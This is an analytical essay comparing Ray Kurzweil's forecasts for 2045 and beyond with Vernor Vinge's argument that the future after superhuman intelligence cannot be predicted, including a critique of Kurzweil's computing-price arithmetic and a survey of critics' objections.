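# Ray Kurzweil's forecasts beyond the singularity and Vernor Vinge's claim that no one can make them

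## What Vinge said cannot be known, and what Kurzweil predicts

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in the near future in which technology produces minds more capable than human ones and history stops following its familiar course. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil did the most to spread the idea. Vinge, who died in 2024, was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer. Kurzweil is an inventor known for his work on character recognition and speech synthesis, and a researcher at Google. Both predicted that machines would surpass people within decades, but they disagreed about what anyone can say about the world after that. Vinge held that human models of the future stop working at that point. Kurzweil adopted the term, dated the event to about 2045, and described the people who will live afterwards, their surroundings and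 their total computing power.

The idea is older than either man's work. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress as approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Vinge first used "singularity" for this at a conference in 1982. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's list of his own essays and talks, gives a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first use of the idea in print.

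### Vinge's argument of 1993

Vinge made the full argument ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) starts from the premise that technology will soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. He names four routes: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Once such entities exist, he argues, they will take over the work of making progress and speed it up. That work includes building still more intelligent entities, which they will do in less time than people needed to build the first.

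Vinge uses evolution to explain why this would be a break rather than more of the acceleration people already know. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each trial has to happen in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. People would then be as unable to form theories about events as animals are to form theories about human affairs.

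That last step rests on an analogy, and speed alone would not support it. Vinge separates two kinds of superior mind. "Weak superhumanity" is human-like thinking that runs faster. To illustrate it, he asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would be some 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Such a mind would make plans at a bewildering rate, but a person with enough time could presumably follow them. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind better in kind. To show the difference, Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. In the NASA text he adds that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before it was sped up. On this view, a mind is out of our reach because of its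 design. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind.

### How far the claim reaches

Vinge did make some predictions about the singularity. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range, which ends in about four years, largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected a runaway that would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. But when he asks what happens a month or two later, or a day or two later, he stops predicting. He writes, "I have only analogies to point to", and compares the event to the rise of humankind.

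The best-known image for this limit is an "opaque wall across the future". Vinge (1993) uses it in both *Technological Singularity*, the *Whole Earth Review* version of his essay, and the NASA text to describe a difficulty that writers of technically careful science fiction had run into. They had once set their wildest extrapolations millions of years ahead, but now the same extrapolations led to the unknowable within decades. Vinge is reporting what happened when skilled people tried to forecast, which is some evidence of a limit but not proof of one.

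Vinge still believes that thinking about strong superhumanity yields "our best guesses" about the world after the singularity, and he makes several. He expects extremely high-bandwidth networking. Minds will probably exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and he asks what becomes of the self when its pieces can be merged or copied. In the best case immortality would be achievable, but a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so an immortal mind would have to grow. In the bad cases humanity dies out, or the nearest thing to a human is a component doing routine work inside a larger mind. Some of this is close to what Kurzweil later predicted, but Vinge gives no dates or quantities and does not rank the good outcomes against the bad.

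Vinge was also not certain that the singularity would happen. In notes written in 2003 for a reprint, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he said he thought the strongest argument against it was that people may get the hardware but never learn to organize it into a superhuman mind. He gave a whole talk on futures without a singularity, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), but still called the singularity the most likely outcome barring catastrophe.

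### Where "event horizon" came from, and what Vinge said later

Many accounts sum up Vinge's view with a different image, the event horizon, which is the surface around a black hole that nothing inside can escape. The phrase does not occur in the 1993 essay. Kurzweil brought it up in an online conversation with Vinge, published as *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted writing on the singularity into three schools and named Vinge's school "Event Horizon". Vinge accepted the phrase when an interviewer used it in a 2008 interview, which appears in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death. He said he was "probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, and that a goldfish could not understand the interview.

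Along with the label, Yudkowsky supplied an argument that is not in Vinge's 1993 essay. The argument is that you must play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move, and you must likewise be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after such minds is "absolutely unpredictable". The chess example does not support so strong a conclusion, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still bet safely on who will win.

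Vinge's wording varied in strength. Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet quotes him telling *Wired* in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, makes a weaker claim. He explains that the word "singularity" fits because what lies beyond it is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", and notes that nothing need become infinite. In the 2007 talk he put it more strongly, saying that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, compared his own remarks on software after the singularity to a tadpole's thoughts on managing wetlands, and said such speculation passes from futurology into fantasy. He also told his audience of systems programmers not to accept any trend extrapolation,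 "however sophisticated", and to work with several scenarios instead. That advice is a problem for Kurzweil, and a lesser one for Vinge, whose own dates rely on a hardware trend.

When Vinge first used the word "singularity" in 1982, the roboticist Hans Moravec objected that someone who grows more intelligent along with the technology will find the transition smooth and perfectly clear: "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge repeated the point with approval in 2002, and in 2008 he granted to Orban that his claim might be "a moot point" if people become smarter as they go. The concession fits a slow transition best. If everything happens in about a hundred hours, which Vinge found frightening but not implausible, few people would have time to become smarter along the way. The concession also covers only the enhanced people of the future, so Vinge's claim still applies to a reader in 1993 or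 now, who has a merely human mind.

The dates did not move. Vinge still thought the range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable in 2003, and Vinge (2010) stood by it again.

### The two definitions

Vinge describes the singularity as the point at which people create, or become, creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect, so that "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, instead defines it as a future period when technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life.

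Vinge defines the singularity by its cause and Kurzweil by the pace of change, so their dates are hard to compare. Yudkowsky, in the audience for the 2002 chat, asked Kurzweil how superintelligent AI in 2029 was consistent with a singularity in the 2040s. Kurzweil answered that a machine able to pass for human in conversation would not immediately tear the fabric of history. That would take further exponential growth, many more such machines, and mature nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules. Yet in the same chat he expected machines to soar past human intelligence by 2029, which is the event Vinge meant. Kurzweil's timetable therefore puts Vinge's singularity around 2029, within Vinge's own range. Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 are dates for different events, and by Vinge's definition Kurzweil's forecasts for the 2030s already concern the period after the singularity,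 which Vinge said no one can predict.

Kurzweil's later definition of the singularity is closer to Vinge's than his earlier one. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he defines it as the event in which people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He says he chose the metaphor because it captures our inability to comprehend such a radical change with our present intelligence.

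### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2045 and after

Kurzweil bases the date of 2045 on the long exponential growth of computing power per dollar. His forecasts for that year and beyond appear in the 2024 book, the 2005 chapter, and the *Epilogue* to the 2005 book. The *Epilogue* gives the largest numbers (Kurzweil, 2005). He puts one human brain at between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations per second (cps).

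| Date | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By 2045 | People have merged with AI and extended their minds "many millions-fold" | *The Singularity is Nearer* |
| After the singularity | No distinction remains between human and machine, or between physical and virtual reality | *The Six Epochs* |
| After the singularity | Superhuman intelligences meet the needs of people who stay unenhanced | *The Six Epochs* |
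| By 2100 | The nonbiological part of our intelligence is trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence | *The Six Epochs* |
| 2099 | Civilization runs at 10^60 cps | *Epilogue* |
| No date | Intelligence saturates the universe, up to a limit of about 10^90 cps | *Epilogue* |

Kurzweil expects the merger to begin before 2045, when people in the 2030s connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He predicts that the machine part will soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. Because biological capacity stays fixed while machine capacity keeps growing exponentially, most of a person's thinking will eventually happen outside the original brain.

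Kurzweil predicts that nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, will merge physical and virtual reality. Some will work inside the nervous system to produce virtual surroundings as convincing as real ones. Others, which he calls foglets, will link up into any physical structure and control images and sound, so that a real room can change as freely as a simulated one.

Kurzweil's cosmic forecasts follow from treating matter as raw material for computing. He predicts that intelligence will first reorganize the matter and energy near Earth into what the 2024 book calls "computronium", matter arranged for the best possible computation. It will then spread outward as fast as information can travel. He suggests that the speed of light may have exceptions, but calls this idea highly speculative. In the *Epilogue* he also mentions theories that would raise the limit on computation to 10^120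 cps, and the possibility of colonizing other universes.

Kurzweil's two figures for the end of the century differ by a factor of about ten billion. He rates a one-kilogram computer of 10^42 cps at 10^16 times the power of all human brains together, which puts humanity at about 10^26 cps. Civilization in 2099 would then have 10^34 times the power of all human brains, but his other figure, "trillions of trillions", is about 10^24 times. Using his highest estimate for the brain reduces the difference to a factor of about ten million.

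Kurzweil's forecast about unenhanced humans is different because it concerns what superior minds will want. He writes that these intelligences will appear to biological people as "our devoted servants", and that this service will take only a trivial part of their capacity. When Kurzweil and Vinge talked in 2002, the science-fiction editor Gardner Dozois asked why such beings would bother. Kurzweil replied that they would value their past as people value theirs, and that they would grow out of human civilization rather than arrive like an alien invasion. Vinge thought this scenario was relatively happy and among the more plausible, but he was not convinced that any particular scenario was the most likely.

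Vinge had pictured something similar in 1993, a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities that grants every safe wish and still has 99.9 percent of its time free. He called this a wonderful dream but argued that rules strict enough to make such a mind safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, which human competition would favour. Kurzweil's answer to Dozois does not meet this objection, because a mind that comes from human civilization can still be the product of a competition that the safer designs lost.

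In 2002, Kurzweil and Vinge disagreed less about whether anyone can describe what follows the singularity than their books suggest. Kurzweil said in the chat, "By definition, we cannot describe processes whose intelligence exceeds our own", and agreed with Vinge that we can only use analogies. Three years later, he published the figure of 10^60 cps and held that humans can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. By 2024 he was more cautious, and wrote in his introduction that no one can say "with confidence" what that life will be like.

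## How Kurzweil arrives at 2045, and whether the curve can carry it

Kurzweil arrives at 2045 by forecasting how much computing $1,000 will buy, multiplying that by what he expects the world to spend on computing, and comparing the total with an estimate of all human brainpower. The total depends mostly on how fast computing gets cheaper. A modest change in that rate, compounded over forty years, changes the total by a factor of millions.

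### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps to build the next. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he compared the process to biological evolution, which uses each capability it develops to produce the next stage sooner. For example, engineers design each new chip on computers that contain earlier chips.

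In its simplest form, the growth in price-performance follows P(t) = P0 × 2^(t/T), where P0 is the starting price-performance, t is the time that has passed, and T is the doubling time. Over ten years, price-performance rises 1,024-fold if it doubles every year, but only 32-fold if it doubles every two years. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the value by ten, this growth is a straight line.

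No single technology sustains this growth for long, and Kurzweil does not expect one to. He holds that each one follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off near its limits. As it levels off, the pressure to find a replacement grows, and the replacement starts a new S-curve. Computing has already passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil's law describes the combined curve. Moore's law, the observation that engineers keep fitting more transistors on a chip, covers only the latest stage, so he expects the growth to continue after Moore's law ends.

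In 2005 Kurzweil claimed that the doubling time was itself shrinking, which is a stronger claim than steady doubling. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a doubling time of three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle of it, and one year by the time of writing. This double exponential growth bends the line on the logarithmic chart upward, and the date of 2045 depends on that bend.

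Kurzweil makes a similar claim about progress in general. In *The Six Epochs* he says that the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He sets the date using calculations per dollar, which can be counted, whereas nobody has a unit for a year of progress.

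### The arithmetic behind 2045

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs the calculation from the third chapter of the 2005 book. The calculation below uses the appendix's figures for the brain.

1. One human brain performs about 10^16 cps. Ten billion brains, a round number for humanity, perform 10^26 cps.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 cps. The world spends about $10^12 a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new machines add up to at least 10^26 cps. That equals all human brains together.
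3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 cps. With the same spending, one year's new machines add up to 10^35 cps.
4. Dividing 10^35 by 10^26 gives a billion.

Some summaries of the book wrongly say that $1,000 will buy a billion times all human intelligence. In Kurzweil's calculation, $1,000 buys the equivalent of all human intelligence, and the factor of a billion comes from the total spending. In his questions and answers on the book, he applies the figure to all the nonbiological intelligence "created in that year".

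AI Impacts points out that the calculation counts only the machines built in a year, although the comparison with humanity should include all the machines in existence. The gap is small, because if price-performance doubles every 16 months and spending stays level, all earlier purchases together add only about one and a half times the computing power bought in the latest year.

The choice of a billionfold expansion is harder to defend. Kurzweil says the singularity will not come in the early 2030s because matching human brainpower is not yet a profound expansion of it. AI Impacts replies that a billionfold expansion might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened, but that the argument gives no reason why a much smaller one would not be enough. The choice hardly affects the date on Kurzweil's curve, where a threshold a thousand times lower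 comes only about five years earlier, but it matters much more if growth is slower.

Getting from the second step to the third, from 10^17 to 10^26 cps in about fifteen years, takes 30 doublings, or one every six months. Kurzweil thought that specialized chips and idle computers on the internet might raise the 10^17 figure to 10^20, but even then price-performance would have to double every nine months. The appendix also fits a curve to twentieth-century machines, and that curve reaches 10^26 cps per $1,000 in 2049. Its value for 2045 is about 2 × 10^24, some forty times lower. A four-year gap is minor in a forecast this long, provided that computing stays on the curve.

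### What Kurzweil's later data give

Computing per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil's 2005 curve implied. In his 2024 book he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as it did in 2005. His chart ends in 2023, so that is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one about every 16 months, which is also the figure he gives in the text. The curve in the 2005 appendix implies a gain of about 220,000-fold over the same period.

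The level is off as well. The appendix expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 cps in 2023. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview, Kurzweil says that the last machine on his chart, a Google computer, performs 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. That is about 80 times less than the appendix expected, and inflation since 2005 explains less than a factor of two. An independent table in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, supports Kurzweil's figure. It puts Nvidia's H100 chip at 1.29 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000 with 8-bit numbers, and at half that with 16-bit numbers.

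The table below starts from 1.3 × 10^14 cps per $1,000 in 2023 and applies the formula for 22 years at different doubling times.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | cps per $1,000 in 2045 | Shortfall from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 months | The rate needed to reach 10^26 | 10^26 | None |
| 12 months | Kurzweil's rate for 2005, held constant | 5 × 10^20 | 180,000 times |
| 16 months | Kurzweil's 2024 book | 1.2 × 10^19 | 8 million times |
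| 18.7 months | Average over his whole chart, 1939 to 2023 | 2.3 × 10^18 | 43 million times |

At the 16-month rate, $1,000 in 2045 buys almost seven orders of magnitude less computation than Kurzweil forecast, and it does not buy 10^26 cps until about 2076. In a 2024 TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil mentioned a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second. If that is also a figure per dollar, starting from it raises the result for 2045 only to about 3 × 10^19 cps.

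Even with this slower growth, if the world spends $1 trillion on computing in 2045, that year's new machines will perform about 120 times as many calculations per second as all human brains, by Kurzweil's estimate of the brain. That is far short of the billionfold expansion he forecast. A year's new machines would first match all human brains in about 2036, only a few years later than he expected.

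Other measurements of hardware are less favourable to him. AI Impacts found that price-performance at the 95th percentile of machines doubled every 3.7 years up to early 2017. At that rate $1,000 would buy about 8 × 10^15 cps in 2045, slightly less than the capacity of one brain. The two rates are not quite comparable, because Kurzweil plots the best machine of each period and his data run through the recent boom in AI chips. Slides from a 2026 workshop at Stanford University show the peak performance of single chips still growing at the pace of Moore's law, but they also describe a slowdown that is worst for memory, and list raw arithmetic as the easiest feature to keep improving. Kurzweil charts only arithmetic, so he probably overstates how fast useful computing gets cheaper.

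### Why the date has not moved

Kurzweil reads the same data as confirming his forecast. After giving the 11,200-fold figure, he writes, "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity." In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he says he is sticking with 2045 and calls his chart an absolutely straight line.

A straight line on that chart means a constant doubling time. The 2005 forecast of 2045 depended on the line bending upward, with the doubling time continuing to fall, but Kurzweil's recent descriptions of the data leave out the bend. He told Bessemer Venture Partners that price-performance "increased by the same amount every year for 80 years". There has been some acceleration, since the doubling time of 16 months is shorter than the whole chart's average of 18.7 months, but it is still longer than the one year he gave in 2005. He still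 told Science Friday that cloud computing gets twice as fast every year for the same money, which is not what his book reports.

The date of an earlier milestone did move. Some twenty years before 2012, Kurzweil predicted in his essay *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* that a personal neural computer would match the brain that year, at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The 2005 appendix gives 2023 for a brain's worth of computing at $1,000. His current data and the 16-month rate give about 2031.

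Kurzweil has also changed his measure. In 2005 he dated the singularity to the year when new machines would have a billion times the power of all human intelligence. The "many millions-fold" increase in his 2024 book compares a person's extended mind with that person's own brain, and the observed growth can come much closer to reaching it. At 10^16 cps per brain, a millionfold extension requires 10^22 cps, which at the 16-month rate would cost about $800,000 a person in 2045. If a brain needs only 10^14 cps, the price falls to about $8,000. The new measure makes the date easier to defend, whether or not Kurzweil adopted it for that reason.

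The lower figure for the brain is Kurzweil's own. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) gives a range of 10^14 to 10^16 cps for reproducing what the brain does, and says he uses the top of it to be conservative. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he had figured on "about a trillion calculations per second" to achieve what humans can do. He had just been quoting figures per dollar, so he may have meant a trillion for each dollar, or 10^15 for $1,000. But even if a whole brain needs only a trillion, the lowest of these estimates, the new machines of 2045 would have about a million times humanity's power, still far short of the billion.

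### Objections to extending the curve

Critics attacked the extrapolation long before these data came in. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that real growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Kurzweil describes a "knee", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon explosive. Modis answers that a quantity growing along an S-curve has only about a hundredfold increase left when it reaches that stage.

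Kurzweil replies that growth continues through a chain of S-curves, in which each technology's growth flattens but the next technology takes over. He adds that the physical limits on computing are remote. The data support him against Modis on one point. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee of the curve, and computing per dollar has since risen 11,200-fold, far more than a hundredfold. But the chain only explains how growth can continue, not how soon the next technology will arrive or how steep its curve will be, and the date depends on both.

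*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a forum post, makes the related complaint that many technologies have violated the law and Kurzweil does not mention them. The 2024 book states the law for "information technologies like computing", which excludes many of the counterexamples. This narrower wording also makes the law less useful for forecasting the rest of life after 2045, because houses, energy and medicine improve exponentially only to the extent that they become information technologies.

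Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made a more basic objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium). One of Kurzweil's charts plots major events in evolution and history against the time until the next event, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points fall on a straight line. The chart stops some decades before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, it implied that the singularity was happening right then. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800, because a chart of this kind always puts the singularity at the date it is drawn. He said exponential curves in general have the same problem, because no part of the curve is special and the near-vertical part always seems to be just ahead.

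Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when time is on an ordinary scale and the measured value is on a logarithmic one, and only after checking that new technologies are available to sustain the growth. The chart of milestones was meant only to show acceleration. He is right about this, and the 2045 calculation does not use that chart. But the rule also applies to his own forecast. The line that fits the rule is the straight one in the 2024 book, and extending it to 2045 gives about 10^19 cps per $1,000.

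On Kelly's broader point, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but he replied that its effects differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 computers in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the internet grew from 10 million to 20 million, the curve had the same shape, but the change affected far more people. This is a good answer, and it shifts the argument from the shape of the curve to the level at which society changes. For the singularity, Kurzweil set that level at a billion times human intelligence, the number for which AI Impacts could find no reason.

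In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves focused on software instead. They argued that faster hardware is not enough without an understanding of how minds work, and that this understanding does not grow exponentially. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". AI Impacts treats the speed at which this understanding grows as a key disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators.

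Kurzweil's reply, which he gave to Kelly in 2006 and again to Allen, is that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain. The genome contains the design and, without its repetitions, comes to only 30 to 100 million bytes. The finished brain is about a billion times more complex because growth repeats the same patterns. The genome's size limits how much information the design can contain, but it is weaker evidence about how long people will need to work out the design, since a short program can be very hard to understand.

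Today's AI systems came mainly from training large neural networks on a great deal of data, without a finished theory of the brain. Kurzweil notes in the 2024 book that such networks can solve problems their builders do not understand. The complexity brake did not hold AI back as Allen and Greaves expected, but the progress also did not come from copying the brain, the route Kurzweil had emphasized. In 2024 he told Bessemer Venture Partners, "I think we have the calculations. We don't have the data." If data are the bottleneck, a chart of computing per dollar is not enough to predict the date.

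Economists doubt that cheap computing will transform everything else. William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), argued that it can make the whole economy take off only if computers and software can replace enough of the other things people buy and enough of the labour that produces them. Otherwise the slow-growing parts of the economy hold back overall growth. Most of his tests for a takeoff in economic data found no sign of one. Kurzweil argues in the 2005 appendix that exponential technology produces exponential economic growth, with recessions as a weak cycle on top. That does not answer Nordhaus, because an economy growing at a steady 2 percent a year is growing exponentially without taking off.

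The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of the 2024 book, also points to the energy and raw materials required, and says that reaching the singularity needs technologies that do not yet exist. Kurzweil told Science Friday that solar and wind energy doubles every four years and could meet all energy needs in about ten years, and that finding materials has always been part of the process. Even if he is right, computing per dollar doubles three times as fast as that energy supply, so chips must keep using less energy per calculation. Otherwise, electricity will limit how much computing the world can run, however cheap the chips become.

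## How Kurzweil justifies forecasting past a rupture

Even a correct growth curve shows only how much computing there will be. Kurzweil also describes how people will live with it, although he expects the change to "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". He has defended such forecasts since 2002 by arguing that growth never becomes infinite, that people who merge with machines will keep up, and that people can reason about what lies beyond a horizon even if nobody can see past it.

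### Finite growth

In *The Six Epochs* Kurzweil writes that growth before mid-century will look vertical but stay finite, so mathematically there is no rupture. He had already taken this position in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange with the philosopher Max More. More distinguished between the singularity as a "wall", a time beyond which nobody can say anything useful, and as a "surge", a fast but continuous passage into a posthuman condition. Kurzweil chose the surge, reasoning that a wall implies infinite change and exponential growth is never infinite.

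Vinge's claim that no one can forecast past the singularity does not depend on infinite change. In a 1998 symposium on his idea, he called the suggestion of infinity probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". His claim rests on the arrival of minds that people cannot model, which could happen even if progress follows a smooth curve. Max More also favoured the surge, but still expected the posthuman condition to be largely, if not completely, incomprehensible to today's humans.

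One of Kurzweil's own examples counts against him. In his 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly, he says that a few small genetic changes, amounting to tens of thousands of bytes of information, separate humans from their primate ancestors. He places chimpanzees just below the threshold for understanding their own intelligence. If he is right, a small, finite change in the genome put most human affairs beyond a chimpanzee's understanding. Finite growth helps a forecaster extrapolate a measured quantity, because the curve has a value at every date, but it is little help in predicting what that quantity will bring about.

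### Keeping up by merging

Kurzweil adds that only people who stay as they are will see the break. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, he told Vinge that anyone who merges with the technology will be able to keep up and will see no rupture. A few months earlier, he had told More that every change will be comprehensible to someone when it occurs, though that someone may be a superintelligence. In the 2024 book, he writes that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt."

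Vinge agreed that this was true for anyone whose intelligence kept pace with Moravec's curve, but said that for someone with only human intellect "the transition could be pretty unknowable". Kurzweil replied that he and Vinge were thinking alike.

Even if people who have merged with machines understand the world of 2045, that does not help Kurzweil, an unenhanced author, describe it in 2005. *The Six Epochs* ends with an imaginary conversation in which George, a machine from 2048, assures Molly, a woman from 2004, that she can understand what he is doing if she really wants to. Kurzweil, who is also a character, adds that she would have to become enhanced.

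The argument also assumes one of Kurzweil's own forecasts, that humans will merge with machines, and it needs this to happen in time. On his timetable, machines pass human intelligence some years before the merger begins, so for a time nobody will have merged with the most capable minds. He says that unaided humans will be unable to follow the machines' cycle of self-improvement. Gardner Dozois, who hosted the chat, suggested that if the AIs are the ones becoming superintelligent, maybe only they will have the singularity. Vinge thought it possible that the second and third generations would follow within weeks, which would leave little time for anyone to get an implant.

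### The black hole comparison

Only Kurzweil's comparison with black holes concerns what an unenhanced forecaster can know. In the *Epilogue* he asks how people with today's brains can imagine what the civilization of 2099 will think and do. He answers that physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. He adds that the particles black holes give off, called Hawking radiation, may carry coded information about the interior. For both reasons he calls seeing past the horizon difficult but not impossible.

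In 2002, Kurzweil told More that a wall of infinite change would be as impenetrable as an event horizon. By 2006, he was describing the horizon as a finite barrier that people can reason past.

Physicists can reason past a black hole's event horizon because they have general relativity, which they have tested repeatedly outside black holes and which gives them no reason to expect different laws just inside. They lose that confidence at the centre, where the theory fails. Vinge had that kind of failure in mind. In 1998 he explained his metaphor as a place where a smooth, simple model stops working and people need a more complicated description. Kurzweil moved the comparison from the centre to the horizon, where the known laws still hold.

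A forecaster therefore needs a counterpart to general relativity, meaning laws that people have tested before the singularity and that superhuman minds cannot change. The laws of physics qualify, since their limits on signals and computation apply to any mind. The law of accelerating returns is a much weaker candidate, because it describes about a century of mostly human engineering and computing has already fallen behind the curve Kurzweil drew in 2005. Kurzweil has no tested law for what superhuman minds will want. He also has no counterpart to Hawking radiation, because no information from after the singularity reaches the present.

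### The case for partial predictability

Other people have proposed better justifications for forecasting past the singularity. For the 1998 symposium *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open email discussion followed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people can predict a good deal about what a superintelligence would do from its values. It would have the technology to make the world fit those values, which would be its makers' own unless they blundered. A forecaster could therefore ask who is likely to build it and what they want. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, which is close to Kurzweil's cosmic forecast but doesn't rely on a growth curve. If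 several superintelligences competed, Bostrom thought people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He conceded that someone who knew a superintelligence's values might still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter serves them best. His approach also depends heavily on the makers not blundering.

Hanson argued against the comparison between people and goldfish. He thought goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, and have sciences of mind and computation that apply to minds quite unlike their own. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually into many possibilities, as it always has, rather than stop at a wall. Finney (1998) argued more modestly in the email discussion that even if we are like ants to these later minds, ants do successfully predict some of what people do.

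Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim of unknowability, but he had also come to find a tamer picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is hardly deeper than a person and the rest works like extraordinarily good intuition. He called "very credible" the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to know. In *Singularity*, a message to the email list, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

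### Which forecasts the arguments can support

If the claim is only that the future becomes less knowable, some forecasts may hold while others fail. The table groups Kurzweil's forecasts by subject and compares them with his three arguments.

| Kind of forecast | Example | Finite growth | Merging with machines | Reasoning from known laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities of computation | 10^60 cps in 2099 | Gives a value for any date, if the growth rate holds | No support | Physics sets a ceiling but no date |
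| Technologies | Nanobots that create virtual reality inside the nervous system | Suggests that enough computing will be available | No support, because merging requires these technologies | Physics can show that a device is possible |
| What the new minds will want | Devoted service to unenhanced people | No support | Some support, if the minds begin as human ones | Economics and natural selection suggest broad tendencies |

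Kurzweil's forecasts about what superintelligences will want are his weakest, and he has hedged them. In the chat he said that superintelligences would value the human past, "for a while anyway". When he remarked that the machines people are building will be closer to us than we are to ants, Vinge answered, "The early machines anyway", and Kurzweil called this a good point. Human values might shape the first generation of machines but matter less in each generation that machines design.

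In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil compares keeping biological humans to preserving the rain forest, and Molly retorts that people have not done that very well. He also points out that the whole biosphere is less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. Keeping humans would therefore take few resources, which removes one motive for getting rid of them but does not give a superintelligence a reason to look after them.

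Kurzweil's numerical forecasts have the best support, but only if growth continues at a known rate after machines take over the research, and Moravec thought it would not.

### When machines do the research

Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil corresponded about the question from 1999 to 2003. Moravec held that curves like Kurzweil's reflect the pace of human researchers and become obsolete once machines do the research. Kurzweil replied that the curves can continue because of machine intelligence. He uses the same idea in *The Six Epochs* against critics who say acceleration must stop when it becomes too fast for people to follow.

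Kurzweil recounts part of the debate in his exchange with More. In his basic model, computing power is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use, so computing power grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth in computing power becomes double exponential.

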